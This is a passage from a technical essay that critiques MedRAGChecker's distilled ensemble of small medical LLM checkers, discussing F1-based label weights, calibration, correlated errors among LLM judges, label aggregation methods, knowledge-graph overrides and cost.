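Like the students' scores, these measure agreement with GPT-4.1. The ensemble has the best overall balance. (The printed macro-F1, 60.5, again doesn't match the mean of the three label scores.)

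The ensemble doesn't beat Med-Qwen2-7B alone on "contradict", although Ji and colleagues credit it with better robustness on contradictions. Their claim is fair in a weaker sense, since the ensemble scores about ten points above the three students' average of 31.0 on that label and 14 points above Med42-Llama3-8B, the recommended single student. They acknowledge that the ensemble may still miss subtle contradictions.

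A fourth student, PMC-LLaMA-13B, was even better at identifying contradictions. It scored 53.1 on "contradict", almost 12 points above the ensemble, with an overall accuracy of 84.5%. Ji and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because it extracted only about one claim per answer, and their recommended ensemble doesn't include it. That is a good reason not to use it for extraction, but it could still be useful for checking claims. In an ensemble of all four students, it would have the largest weight on "contradict", at 0.363. Its F1 on "entail" was only 34.1, and class-specific weights should suit a model this uneven.

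The ensemble's 1.8-point gain in accuracy can't be credited to the weights, because Ji and colleagues report no plain average of the same students, no majority vote and no version with one weight per student. Averaging several models often improves accuracy by itself, and the pattern of gains suggests that it did so here. The ensemble improved on the best student for "entail", where the weights are nearly equal, but not for "contradict", where they differ most.

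The ensemble's 1.8-point gain over Med42-Llama3-8B is uncertain. The training settings list an evaluation subset of 1,000 examples, and 1.8 points on a set that size is 18 claims. If exactly one of the two was right on 100 claims, the split would be 59 to 41, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. With 50 such claims, the split would be 34 to 16, and the chance would be under 2%. The loss on "contradict" is even smaller. With 50 contradictions in the test set and 50 claims flagged, one extra hit raises F1 by two points, so the ensemble and Med-Qwen2-7B are effectively tied on that label.

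### What F1 hides about a student

F1 combines precision and recall, so students with opposite weaknesses can end up with almost the same weight. Take three invented students and 1,000 development claims, of which 50 are contradictions:

| | Cautious student | Eager student | Middling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged as contradictions | 20 | 120 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 16 | 36 | 20 |
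| Precision | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Recall | 32% | 72% | 40% |
| F1 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 40.0 |
| Weight from precision | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Weight from recall | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Weight from F1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The F1 weights are nearly equal, even though each student is more reliable on a different label. When the cautious student flags a claim, it is right 80% of the time, compared with only 30% for the eager student. But only 1.6% of the claims the eager student leaves unflagged are contradictions, compared with 3.5% for the cautious student.

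Precision weights make good use of the claims the cautious student flags but little use of the claims the eager student leaves unflagged. Recall weights do the opposite, and they are also easy to exploit, because a student that labels every claim "contradict" has perfect recall on that label and would get the largest weight. F1 weights prevent this exploit. But a single number per label can't show that a student is reliable when it assigns the label and unreliable when it doesn't. Capturing that difference takes the student's full confusion matrix, which records how often it mistakes each label for each of the others.

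F1 weights also change with the mix of labels, even if the students don't. *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021) gives a formula for F1 at any prevalence. If $\pi$ is the share of contradictions, $r$ the student's recall on them, and $f$ the share of other claims that it wrongly flags, the formula simplifies to

$$F1 = \frac{2r\pi}{\pi + r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

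If $\pi$ rises from the example's 5% to 25% while every student keeps the same $r$ and $f$, false alarms matter less, and the three F1 scores become 48.0, 72.5 and 53.5. The eager student's weight rises from 0.33 to 0.42, and the cautious student's falls from 0.36 to 0.28, taking it from the largest weight to the smallest. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows more generally that two classifiers can swap ranks on F1 when only the mix of classes changes. Weights based on precision also change, but those based on recall stay the same.

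The mix of labels in MedRAGChecker varies a lot between datasets. In one set of figures, GPT-4.1 labels 5% of the claims in Med42-Llama3-8B's answers to PubMedQA as contradictions, and 48% of those in its answers to MedRedQA. The published rule gives each student one weight per label, regardless of dataset. Weights that suit PubMedQA's research abstracts may therefore be wrong for MedRedQA's Reddit posts.

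An alternative is to use Youden's $J$, which is recall on a label minus the rate of false alarms, or $r - f$. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing an LLM judge. (With two labels, balanced accuracy is just $(J+1)/2$, so both rank judges identically.) Their argument concerns rates. If a share $x$ of one model's answers is really bad, the judge will report

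$$y = rx + f(1-x) = f + Jx$$

If two models' true rates differ by ten points, a judge with $J = 0.6$ will show a difference of six points. This shrinkage is relevant to MedRAGChecker's checker because MedRAGChecker compares medical models by their contradiction rates.

Collot and colleagues give a real example with 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them safety violations:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
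| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| False alarms among the other responses | 15% | 8% |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Youden's $J$ | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Weight from F1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Weight from $J$ | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The weights in the last two rows follow from their scores. F1 slightly favours judge B, whereas $J$ clearly favours judge A. In a simulation of 100,000 cases, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1 and 70.7% for macro-F1. The simulated judges had recall and false-alarm rates drawn at random between 0 and 1, so many were far worse than any checker a developer would consider. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller among good judges. The simulation also selects one judge rather than combining several.

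With three labels, $J$ depends partly on the label mix. If a student falsely flags 2% of neutral claims but 10% of entailed ones, its overall false-alarm rate depends on how common each type is.

None of these measures corrects the teacher's own errors. If GPT-4.1 overuses "contradict" on the Reddit questions, the rule gives the most influence to the student that best reproduces this error. Weights estimated from a few hundred human-labelled claims would avoid that, but a sample that small would contain few examples of the rare labels, making the weights for those labels less reliable.

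### How noisy the weights are

Suppose the development data contain 50 contradictions and a student flags 50 claims, 20 of them correctly, so its F1 is 40. The student, the teacher or both label 80 claims "contradict", and they agree on 20 of those, or 25%. A 95% interval for that share runs from about 17% to 35%, which corresponds to an F1 of roughly 28 to 52.

If Med-Qwen2-7B's F1 score of 42.4 were off by up to 12 points either way, its weight on "contradict" could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.52, even if the other students' scores were exact. In the worked case, "contradict" wins only if that weight is above about 0.40, which requires an F1 of at least 34. If the true score were 33, which is within the 12-point margin, the ensemble should have accepted the claim.

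In one passage, the paper names Med42-Llama3-8B as an example of a student strong on contradictions, although its test score on that label is only 27.3. If that passage reflects the development data, the actual weights favoured a different student from the one that did best on the test. The passage could also be a mistake.

A developer can reduce the noise by pulling each score towards the average of all students on that label:

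$$\tilde F_m^{(y)} = (1-\lambda)\,F1_m^{(y)} + \lambda\,\overline{F1}^{(y)}$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the original rule, and with $\lambda = 1$ all the weights are equal. At $\lambda = 0.5$, Med-Qwen2-7B's weight on "contradict" falls from 0.455 to 0.394. The value of $\lambda$ should be larger when the development data contain fewer examples of a label.

### Adding probabilities that don't mean the same thing

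The weights come from F1, which depends only on the labels each student predicts, but the ensemble adds up probabilities. An over-confident student therefore gets the same weights as a well-calibrated one that predicts the same labels, and its exaggerated probabilities dominate the sum.

In the worked case, Meditron3-8B gives "entail" a probability of 0.55. If it instead gave "entail" 0.95, "neutral" 0.02 and "contradict" 0.03, its chosen label would be the same, but the weighted sums would be 0.589 for "entail" and 0.405 for "contradict". The combined result would then go against the specialist's label only because the student with the lowest weight on contradictions was more confident.

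This is a realistic risk, because MedRAGChecker's students apparently learned from hard labels, which tend to make models over-confident. Ji and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they combined the checker with a knowledge graph. The graph's raw scores clustered in a narrow range, so the final verdicts changed sharply with the weight given to the graph. Rescaling the scores from 0 to 1 on the development data made the results much more stable. Ji and colleagues report no such correction for the students' probabilities.

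The usual fix is to fit a temperature for each student on development data before combining them. This adds only one number per student, which is easier to estimate than three class weights because every development claim contributes to it. A simpler option is to ignore the probabilities and count each student's chosen label as one vote, multiplied by the student's weight for that label. In the worked case, "entail" would then win by 0.707 to 0.455, and the specialist would get no credit for a close decision that it nearly got right.

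### Label weights in a fact-checking contest

Chiang, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Team Trifecta at Factify5WQA*, tried class-specific weights on a similar task. Their contest data had 15,000 claims with evidence and the labels support, neutral and refute, including 2,250 claims for validation and 2,250 for the final test. They fine-tuned two versions of DeBERTaV3-large, an encoder, that differed in how much text they could read. For each label $y$, they combined the two models' probabilities with a separate weight:

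$$P'(y) = W_y\,P_1(y) + (1-W_y)\,P_2(y)$$

This has the same form as MedRAGChecker's rule with two students, but the weights don't have to come from F1 scores. Chiang and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. They also tried raising the probabilities to powers, which makes a model's confident predictions count for more or less:

| Method | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Encoder with the shorter input | 84.62% |
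| Encoder with the longer input | 85.02% |
| Both, with a weight for each label | 85.64% |
| Both, with a weight and a power for each label | 85.87% |
| Both, with one weight and one power per model | 86.09% |
| The same, plus a third model | 86.44% |

The label weights beat the better encoder by 0.6 points, or 14 of the 2,250 claims. The version that gives each model the same weight for every label gained another 10 claims. The comparison isn't clean, because the second version also uses powers and restricts its weights less. But the experiment offers no evidence that separate weights for each label are worth having, and it too lacks a plain average for comparison.

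Two versions of the same encoder may not be the best test of per-label weighting, since they probably have similar strengths. Chiang and colleagues note that all their models had trouble recognizing supported claims, which limited what the ensemble could gain on that label. Weighting only changes how much each model's prediction counts, so it does little for a label that every model predicts poorly.

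On the test set, the ensemble did much worse than its members. All the scores were lower because a claim counted as correct only if the system also answered questions about it correctly. With the same question-answering model each time, the ensemble scored 60.80%, compared with 69.56% for the fine-tuned encoder and 68.80% for the third model. The submitted ensemble was apparently the three-model version without label weights, so this result isn't direct evidence against class-specific weights.

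Chiang and colleagues suspect that the weights and powers overfitted the validation data. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the formula has only six adjustable numbers, and tuning them on 2,250 claims should not normally cause a drop of almost nine points. A fault in how the test predictions were combined, or some difference between the validation and test data, could also have contributed. The tuned ensemble gained 1.4 points in validation but lost 8.8 on the test, so developers should always check a tuned ensemble on claims that were not used for tuning.

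### When separate weights are worth estimating

F1 is a sensible choice of weight, but no theory singles it out. Kuncheva and Rodríguez (2012), in *A weighted voting framework for classifiers ensembles*, derive the weights that minimize errors under stated assumptions. Their classifiers vote for a single label and don't give probabilities. Let $r_{ik}$ be classifier $i$'s recall on label $k$, and let $c$ be the number of labels. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed, and spread them evenly over the wrong labels, then

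$$P(k \mid \text{votes}) \;\propto\; P(k) \prod_{i \text{ voted } k} r_{ik} \prod_{i \text{ voted otherwise}} \frac{1-r_{ik}}{c-1}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote. Each vote for $k$ has the weight

$$\log\frac{r_{ik}}{1-r_{ik}} + \log(c-1)$$

and each label also gets a constant, $\log P(k) + \sum_i \log(1-r_{ik})$, whoever votes for it. The weights depend on recall alone, but the constant takes account of how common the label is and of how much a missing vote means.

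Suppose Med-Qwen2-7B votes "contradict" and the other two vote "entail". Let their recalls be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.20 on "contradict" and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45 on "entail" (all invented). Without the label frequencies, the products are

$$\text{contradict: } 0.50 \times \frac{0.75}{2} \times \frac{0.80}{2} = 0.075 \qquad\qquad \text{entail: } \frac{0.60}{2} \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.0675$$

The specialist outvotes the other two students because they miss most contradictions, so their failure to report one is weak evidence against it. But if entailed claims are three times as common as contradictions, the "entail" product triples to 0.2025 and "entail" wins easily. MedRAGChecker's rule has no factor for label frequency, but it has less need for one because the students' probabilities already reflect how common each label was in training.

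The assumptions don't fit medical claims very well. Under them, a student with a recall of 0.25 on contradictions would label 37.5% of contradictions "entail" and another 37.5% "neutral". A real student trained mostly on neutral claims would probably mislabel far more contradictions as "neutral" than as "entail". The specialist wins in the example partly because of that unrealistic even split.

Kuncheva and Rodríguez also show that using a separate weight for every student and label, though better in theory, can do worse in practice because it requires estimating more numbers. With three students and three labels, it requires 12 numbers, including the label frequencies, while one weight per student requires 6. In simulations that used the exact values, separate weights had only a slight advantage. In tests on 73 real datasets, with 100 decision trees in each ensemble, no rule was best everywhere.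 One weight per model tended to do better on problems with a few unbalanced classes, which describes entail, neutral and contradict fairly well. Three language models differ a great deal from 100 decision trees, but these results are still a reason to start with one weight per student.

A developer can test whether class-specific weights help a particular set of students. Once each student's probabilities for the development claims are saved, comparing a plain average, one weight per student, and class-specific weights takes seconds and no further model calls. To keep the comparison fair, the developer should compute the weights on one part of the data, score them on another, and then swap the parts. If class-specific weights don't find clearly more contradictions than a plain average at the same number of false alarms, the plain average is the safer choice because it has no fitted weights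 that could be wrong for the next set of questions.

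## Other ways to combine checkers, and what shared errors cost

A group of checkers can correct a mistake only if some of its members don't make it. If checkers that are each 80% accurate made mistakes independently, a majority vote would be 89.6% accurate with three checkers, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. Real checkers gain much less, because they tend to fail on the same claims.

### Counting effective votes

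Suppose that $m$ checkers have the same error rate and that the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. Score each checker 1 on a claim it gets wrong and 0 on a claim it gets right, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that score. The average score of the $m$ checkers then has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+(m-1)\rho\right)$$

For $n$ independent checkers the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

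$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Three checkers are equivalent to 3 independent votes if $\rho = 0$, about 1.7 if $\rho = 0.4$, and 1 if $\rho = 1$. The number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a hundred checkers are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent votes.

The effective number doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be, because that also depends on how the errors overlap. Here are four ways in which three checkers could each get 200 of 1,000 claims wrong:

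| Pattern of errors | $\rho$ | None wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 512 | 384 | 96 | 8 | 89.6% |
| Shared by all three or by none | 0.4 | 608 | 288 | 0 | 104 | 89.6% |
| A mixture | 0.4 | 627 | 230 | 58 | 85 | 85.8% |
| Shared mostly by two at a time | 0.4 | 704 | 0 | 288 | 8 | 70.4% |

In the last row, the vote is less accurate than a single checker because two wrong checkers outvote the one that is right. In the second row, the vote is as accurate as it would be if the checkers' errors were independent, but every wrong verdict is unanimous, so disagreement between checkers can't be used to detect errors.

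Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found signs of errors concentrated in subgroups when ten LLM judges chose the better of two responses. Removing one cluster of judges that tended to err together corrected 104 of 319 wrong majorities. (The same removal could also spoil some majorities that were right.)

### Students of one teacher

Distilled checkers have an obvious reason to err together, since they learned from the same labels. Take a teacher that is right on 80% of two-label claims and three students that each copy its label 90% of the time, independently of one another. One student is then right on

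$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 74\%$$

of the claims. Any two students are both wrong on

$$0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2 = 17\%$$

of them, whereas independent errors would coincide on only $0.26^2 \approx 6.8\%$. The correlation is 0.53, and the three students are worth about 1.5 votes.

| | Agreement with the teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Majority of three students | 97.2% | 78.3% |
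| Majority of a very large number | 100% | 80.0% |

Voting corrects errors that individual students make in copying the teacher, but it also restores the teacher's label where the teacher is wrong. Accuracy therefore improves less than agreement with the teacher does. MedRAGChecker's ensemble gained 1.8 points of agreement with GPT-4.1, and its gain in agreement with people could well be smaller.

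Developers can detect these shared errors only with human labels, because scoring the students against the teacher would hide them completely. In the example, the students disagree with the teacher's labels independently of each other, so a developer who treated those labels as correct would measure a correlation of zero instead of 0.53.

Ji and colleagues give no error correlations for MedRAGChecker's three students. The closest evidence comes from two Qwen judges that Hossain and colleagues trained identically except for the random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added only 0.11 effective votes to the group. MedRAGChecker's students start from different models, which should make their errors less correlated, but they also share a teacher.

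### Nine judges worth two votes

Large models from different companies also share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine LLMs from seven model families label 1,000 sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli used the most common label as the reference.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.39 |
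| Effective votes | 2.18 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% |
| Predicted accuracy if the same judges erred independently | about 94% |

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. On a second set of sentence pairs, the majority vote scored 77.7% and the best single judge scored 84.2%, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge.

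The judges' errors overlapped most on contradictions, where the nine judges were equivalent to 1.85 independent votes, compared with 2.40 on neutral pairs. In about half of the unanimous failures, the judges answered "contradict" when people had chosen another label. GPT-4.1 seems to make the same mistake on MedRAGChecker's Reddit questions, so a panel of large judges might not have corrected those training labels.

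Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and some "errors" on those pairs are just minority readings. But ambiguity isn't the main cause of the shared errors, because the nine judges were worth only 2.67 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Using models from different companies helped little, since errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. For developers who want to measure this themselves, the estimate of effective votes settled after 200 to 300 labelled examples.

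Accurate judges can still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that averaged 92% accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.56 between the models' errors. The correlation between the frontier models' errors and those of small open models was only 0.07. Combining six frontier models with five small ones roughly doubled the effective votes, from 1.88 to 3.83, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But the three frontier models alone reached 93.3%, so adding independent checkers helps only if they are also accurate enough.

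Giving the checkers good evidence reduces shared errors. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on false claims made by changing a number or a name in a true one. Without evidence, the models tended to accept the same false claims, with correlations of 0.40 for numbers and 0.37 for names. On a separate set of 190 scientific claims that the literature contradicts, the three models unanimously accepted 10 without evidence and none with the relevant abstract. Their errors were still somewhat correlated with the abstracts provided (0.11). The abstracts were trusted references, and misleading retrieved passages could mislead every checker at once.

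### Estimating reliability without true labels

The F1-based weights require reference labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method that estimates each checker's full confusion matrix without any true labels. For checker $m$, let $C^{(m)}_{kl}$ be the probability that it answers $l$ when the true label is $k$, and let $\pi_k$ be the share of claims whose true label is $k$. The method starts from the majority vote as a rough guess, then repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing:

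1. It computes the probability of each true label for every claim $i$, given the checkers' answers $l_{im}$:

$$T_i(k) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_m C^{(m)}_{k\,l_{im}}$$

2. It treats those probabilities as fractional labels and re-estimates the matrices and label shares from all $N$ claims:

$$C^{(m)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,l_{im}=l} T_i(k)}{\sum_i T_i(k)}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_i(k)$$

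A full matrix can use information that a single weight per label throws away. Suppose that one student specializes in contradictions and the other two usually mistake them for neutral claims. These are invented rates for the answers that matter here:

| True label | Share of claims | Specialist answers "contradict" | Each other student answers "entail" | Each other student answers "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
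| Entail | 15% | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Neutral | 80% | 3% | 5% | 90% |
| Contradict | 5% | 50% | 10% | 65% |

If the specialist outputs "contradict" and the other two checkers both output "entail", the probability of a contradiction is 11%. If the other two both output "neutral", it is 34%, because they usually output "neutral" when they miss a contradiction. A weighted vote with one weight per label would give "contradict" the same score in both cases.

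It may seem impossible to measure accuracy without knowing any right answers, but agreement rates contain the necessary information. Take checkers A, B and C with two labels, and assume that each is equally accurate on both labels and errs independently. If $g_{AB}$ is the share of claims on which A and B agree, and $a$ is A's accuracy, then

$$2a - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2g_{AB}-1)(2g_{AC}-1)}{2g_{BC}-1}}$$

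Suppose A and B agree on 74% of claims, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The formula gives accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C.

Correlated errors break this calculation. Let the three accuracies stay the same, but let B and C share enough mistakes to agree on 80% of claims, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.49. The formula now returns:

| Checker | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
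|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 97% |
| C | 70% | 82% |

The best checker now appears to be the worst because the other two agree with each other. Dawid and Skene's method depends on the same assumption, that the checkers err independently once the true label is fixed. If several checkers are distilled from GPT-4.1, the hidden label that best explains their agreement may be GPT-4.1's label rather than the true one. An outside checker that correctly disagreed with GPT-4.1 would then look unreliable.

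In Kohli's main test, the method scored 70.7%, slightly below the 72.0% of a plain majority vote. Across three other datasets it gained at most 0.8 points. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled data gained no more than 0.2 points on any dataset. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) argues that weighted voting assumes independent judges, which is unlikely when they have similar training data, architectures and prompts. *AGORA* (2026) notes that estimating the matrices from a limited number of items also introduces error. With three students and three labels, the method must estimate 20 independent numbers, and those for contradictions depend on the fewest claims.

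Hossain and colleagues tested two rules that give agreement less weight when the judges' errors are correlated. On eight factuality datasets from LLM-AggreFact, neither rule selected more accurate verdicts than majority voting.

### Weaver, and why weights helped there

The best results for weights learned from agreement come from a different task, choosing the right answer to a mathematics or science question. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, present Weaver, which combines 33 open models that score answers. Weaver converts each score to a yes-or-no vote, drops the least useful models, and estimates the reliability of the rest from how often pairs of them agree. It uses true labels for only 1% of the data, for example to set the voting thresholds. For each question, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers and each method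 chose one:

| Method | Average success on four test sets |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Plain average of ten leading scoring models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect choice | 91.9% |

The plain average in the table uses fewer models than Weaver, so the gap of almost 19 points doesn't measure the benefit of weighting alone. When both methods used the same models, Weaver's advantage was 2.4 to 10.1 points.

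Weaver also assumes independent errors, but it probably succeeded partly because its models differed in quality, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart. Even rough weights help when some models are that much worse than others. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, which left little for weights to correct. MedRAGChecker's students are also close in overall accuracy and differ mainly on "contradict".

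Saad-Falcon and colleagues then distilled Weaver into an encoder with 396 million parameters, using Weaver's estimated probability that each answer is correct as a soft label. The student keeps 98.7% of the ensemble's accuracy according to their abstract, but 98.2% according to the main text. *Weaver*, a shorter account for general readers by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen, gives the figure as "up to 98.7%".

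The student was trained on 80% of the data and tested on the other 20%, so the result covers only familiar kinds of questions. One of the test sets, GPQA Diamond, has just 198 questions. If the data was split by question, about 40 were left for testing, and each counted for 2.5 percentage points. That is too few to measure a loss of one or two percent. Still, the approach would suit MedRAGChecker, because a developer could train one model on the ensemble's averaged probabilities and run one student per claim instead of three. That model would inherit the errors the three students share.

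### Learning the combination from labelled data

If human labels are available, a developer can train a small model to combine the checkers' scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$. Logistic regression is the simplest choice:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(b + \sum_{j} w_j s_j\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training fits all the weights together, so two near-identical checkers share the influence that one would have had. The F1-based rule computes each checker's score separately and counts duplicates twice.

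Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested learned combinations of scorers on answers from four LLMs. The scorers judge an answer without evidence, using signals such as whether the LLM gives the same answer when asked again, how probable its words were, and whether it rates its own answer as correct. In 30 of 32 settings, the best learned combination was better than the best single scorer at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled examples. When the test questions came from a different dataset in the same field, the best combination still did better in 23 of 28 settings.

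The gains were often small. On programming problems, for example, ROC-AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.88 for GPT-4o. Combining scores based only on word probabilities from a single answer helped little, while combining scores that compare several sampled answers did almost as well as combining all the scores. This fits the argument about shared errors, since different formulas applied to the same word probabilities add little new information.

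A contest entry for checking real-world claims against web pages had less success. Ullrich, Mlynář and Drchal (2024), in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC*, averaged the label probabilities of an LLM with those of a fine-tuned encoder:

| Checker | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 63% | 39 |
| GPT-4o alone | 72% | 46 |
| 70% GPT-4o, 30% encoder | 72% | 45 |
| 50% GPT-4o, 50% encoder | 70% | 43 |
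| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 64% | 49 |
| 70% Claude, 30% encoder | 66% | 50 |
| 50% Claude, 50% encoder | 68% | 47 |

The encoder improved Claude's accuracy but never GPT-4o's, and Ullrich and colleagues left it out of their final system. The encoder was less accurate than GPT-4o, and it read questions and answers that an LLM had extracted from the web pages. If the LLM misread a page, the encoder's input contained the same mistake.

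They also tried logistic regression, which never predicted two of the four labels, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". Fewer than 7% of the training claims had conflicting evidence. A learned combination can therefore fail to predict rare labels, as a student model can, so a developer should check its recall on each label before using it.

### A signal from outside the teacher

A knowledge graph can catch errors that all the students inherited, because its facts don't come from GPT-4.1. Ji and colleagues match the subject and object of each claim to entries in a medical graph and compute a score $s$ for how plausible the graph makes the claim. If $p$ is the students' combined probability of "entail", the final probability is

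$$P^* = \begin{cases} \sigma\big(\beta\,\text{logit}(p) + (1-\beta)\,\text{logit}(s)\big) & \text{if } p > 0.7 \text{ and } s < 0.3 \\ p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{logit}(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$. The graph has a say only when the students are confident of "entail" and the graph strongly disagrees. This happened for 12.3% of the claims that they could match to it.

This caution is sensible because most accepted claims are usually right. Suppose that students accept 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a graph flags 60 of the wrong ones. If it also flags 10% of the 900 right ones, overriding the students on every flag would correct 60 verdicts but make 90 correct ones wrong. Overriding reduces the number of errors here only if the graph flags fewer than 6.7% of the right claims.

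For the aspirin claim, the students' score is 0.93 and the graph score is 0.05. The paper's illustration combines them into a final probability of 0.18, which rejects the claim. With the recommended $\beta = 0.7$, however, the formula gives 0.72, and the claim still passes. Getting 0.18 requires a $\beta$ of about 0.26, so a developer who copies the recommended settings may get a much weaker safeguard than the example suggests.

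The reported totals don't fit the rule either, since the rule can only lower the probability of "entail". The share of entailed claims rose for all three answering models, for example from 62.3% to 69.6% for Med-Qwen2-7B. The cause may be a later step that converts $P^*$ back into three label probabilities. That step replaces the students' original "entail" score with log-odds, which could raise "entail" even where the graph had no effect.

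The best evidence for the graph is the human check of 86 claims whose verdict it changed. The paper reports that agreement with the annotators rose from 63.4% without the graph to 69.8% with it. These figures can't both be right under the paper's definition of a changed verdict, which is that one system answers "entail" and the other doesn't. At most one system can match the human label on each claim, so the two percentages can't add up to more than 100.

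Even at face value, the gain is only five or six claims. Ji and colleagues report that the graph corrected the verdict in 31% of the cases, or about 27 claims, which would mean that it made about 21 correct verdicts wrong. If the graph were equally likely to correct or spoil a verdict, a split at least that uneven would occur almost half the time among 48 claims. The annotators judged only from the retrieved passages, so if the graph correctly rejected a dangerous claim that a bad passage supported, that also counted as an error. The study is therefore a poor test of the graph's main purpose, which is to add medical knowledge that the passages lack.

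### When the graph is incomplete

A missing relation can look like evidence against a claim. Ji and colleagues compared DRKG, a graph built for finding new uses for drugs, with BioPortal, a much broader collection of medical vocabularies. DRKG covered 62.7% of the pairs of entities in the claims, and BioPortal covered 94.2%. The table shows what share of claims the complete checker labelled "contradict":

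| Model that wrote the answers | Students alone | With DRKG | With BioPortal, always applied | With BioPortal, only on strong conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-Qwen2-7B | 20.7% | 10.4% | 20.8% | 9.1% |
| Med42-Llama3-8B | 24.3% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Meditron3-8B | 14.6% | 27.3% | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Average | 19.9% | 21.1% | 20.4% | 15.0% |

DRKG almost doubled the contradiction rate for Meditron3-8B, which Ji and colleagues attribute to false alarms on claims that the graph doesn't cover. That is plausible, but DRKG also halved the rate for Med-Qwen2-7B, and there are no human labels to show which changes were improvements. The paper's headline rise from 29.2% to 34.2% with DRKG matches the data only if PMC-LLaMA-13B is included, and the main comparison leaves that model out. The average rise for the three main models is 1.2 points.

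Coverage isn't the only difference between the graphs, because they also compute plausibility differently. DRKG's score starts from

$$\sigma\left(-\lVert \mathbf{e}_h + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{e}_t \rVert\right)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_h$, $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ are lists of numbers that represent the subject, relation and object. A distance can't be negative, so this value never exceeds 0.5, even for a relation that fits the graph perfectly. Unless later adjustments raise the score, it can only count against a claim. BioPortal has the opposite weakness. As the paper describes it, a drug and a disease score 0.9 if the drug's entry lists the disease as either an indication or a contraindication, so a claim that recommends a forbidden treatment could look highly plausible.

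Matching claims to the graph adds errors. In a sample of 100 claims matched to DRKG, annotators accepted the subject in 78% of cases, the object in 76% and the relation in 89%. At most 76% of the matches can be right in all three parts, and only about 53% are if the errors are independent. Ji and colleagues report that when the graph changed a verdict, the change was a correction in 72% of cases about drugs and side effects but only 51% of those about genes and diseases, and it was harmful in 23% of those about lifestyle. A developer could therefore limit the graph to claims about drugs and treat a missing relation as no evidence either way.

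## What is saved, and when to send a claim back to the large model

Ji and colleagues ran MedRAGChecker's three students on a single Nvidia A100, which took about 0.3 seconds and cost about $0.0004 per claim. GPT-4.1 took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.02 per claim, so the students were about seven times faster and 50 times cheaper. Checking the answers to 100 questions took 2.5 minutes with the students and 18 minutes with GPT-4.1.

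The savings in money and time both depend on how the models run. At 180 claims a minute, $0.0004 per claim comes to $4.32 an hour, presumably the rent for the card, which is the same when the card is idle. A hospital that checks 1,000 claims an hour would therefore pay $0.0043 per claim, and one that checks 216 would pay $0.02, the same as for GPT-4.1. Eighteen minutes is enough time for about 510 consecutive calls of 2.1 seconds each, so Ji and colleagues probably called GPT-4.1 one claim at a time. Making ten calls in parallel would cut the wait to under two minutes.

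The 400-fold saving in *MiniCheck* was larger because its student model is much smaller and was compared with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. Hosted models have since become far cheaper.

### The price of a cheap hosted model

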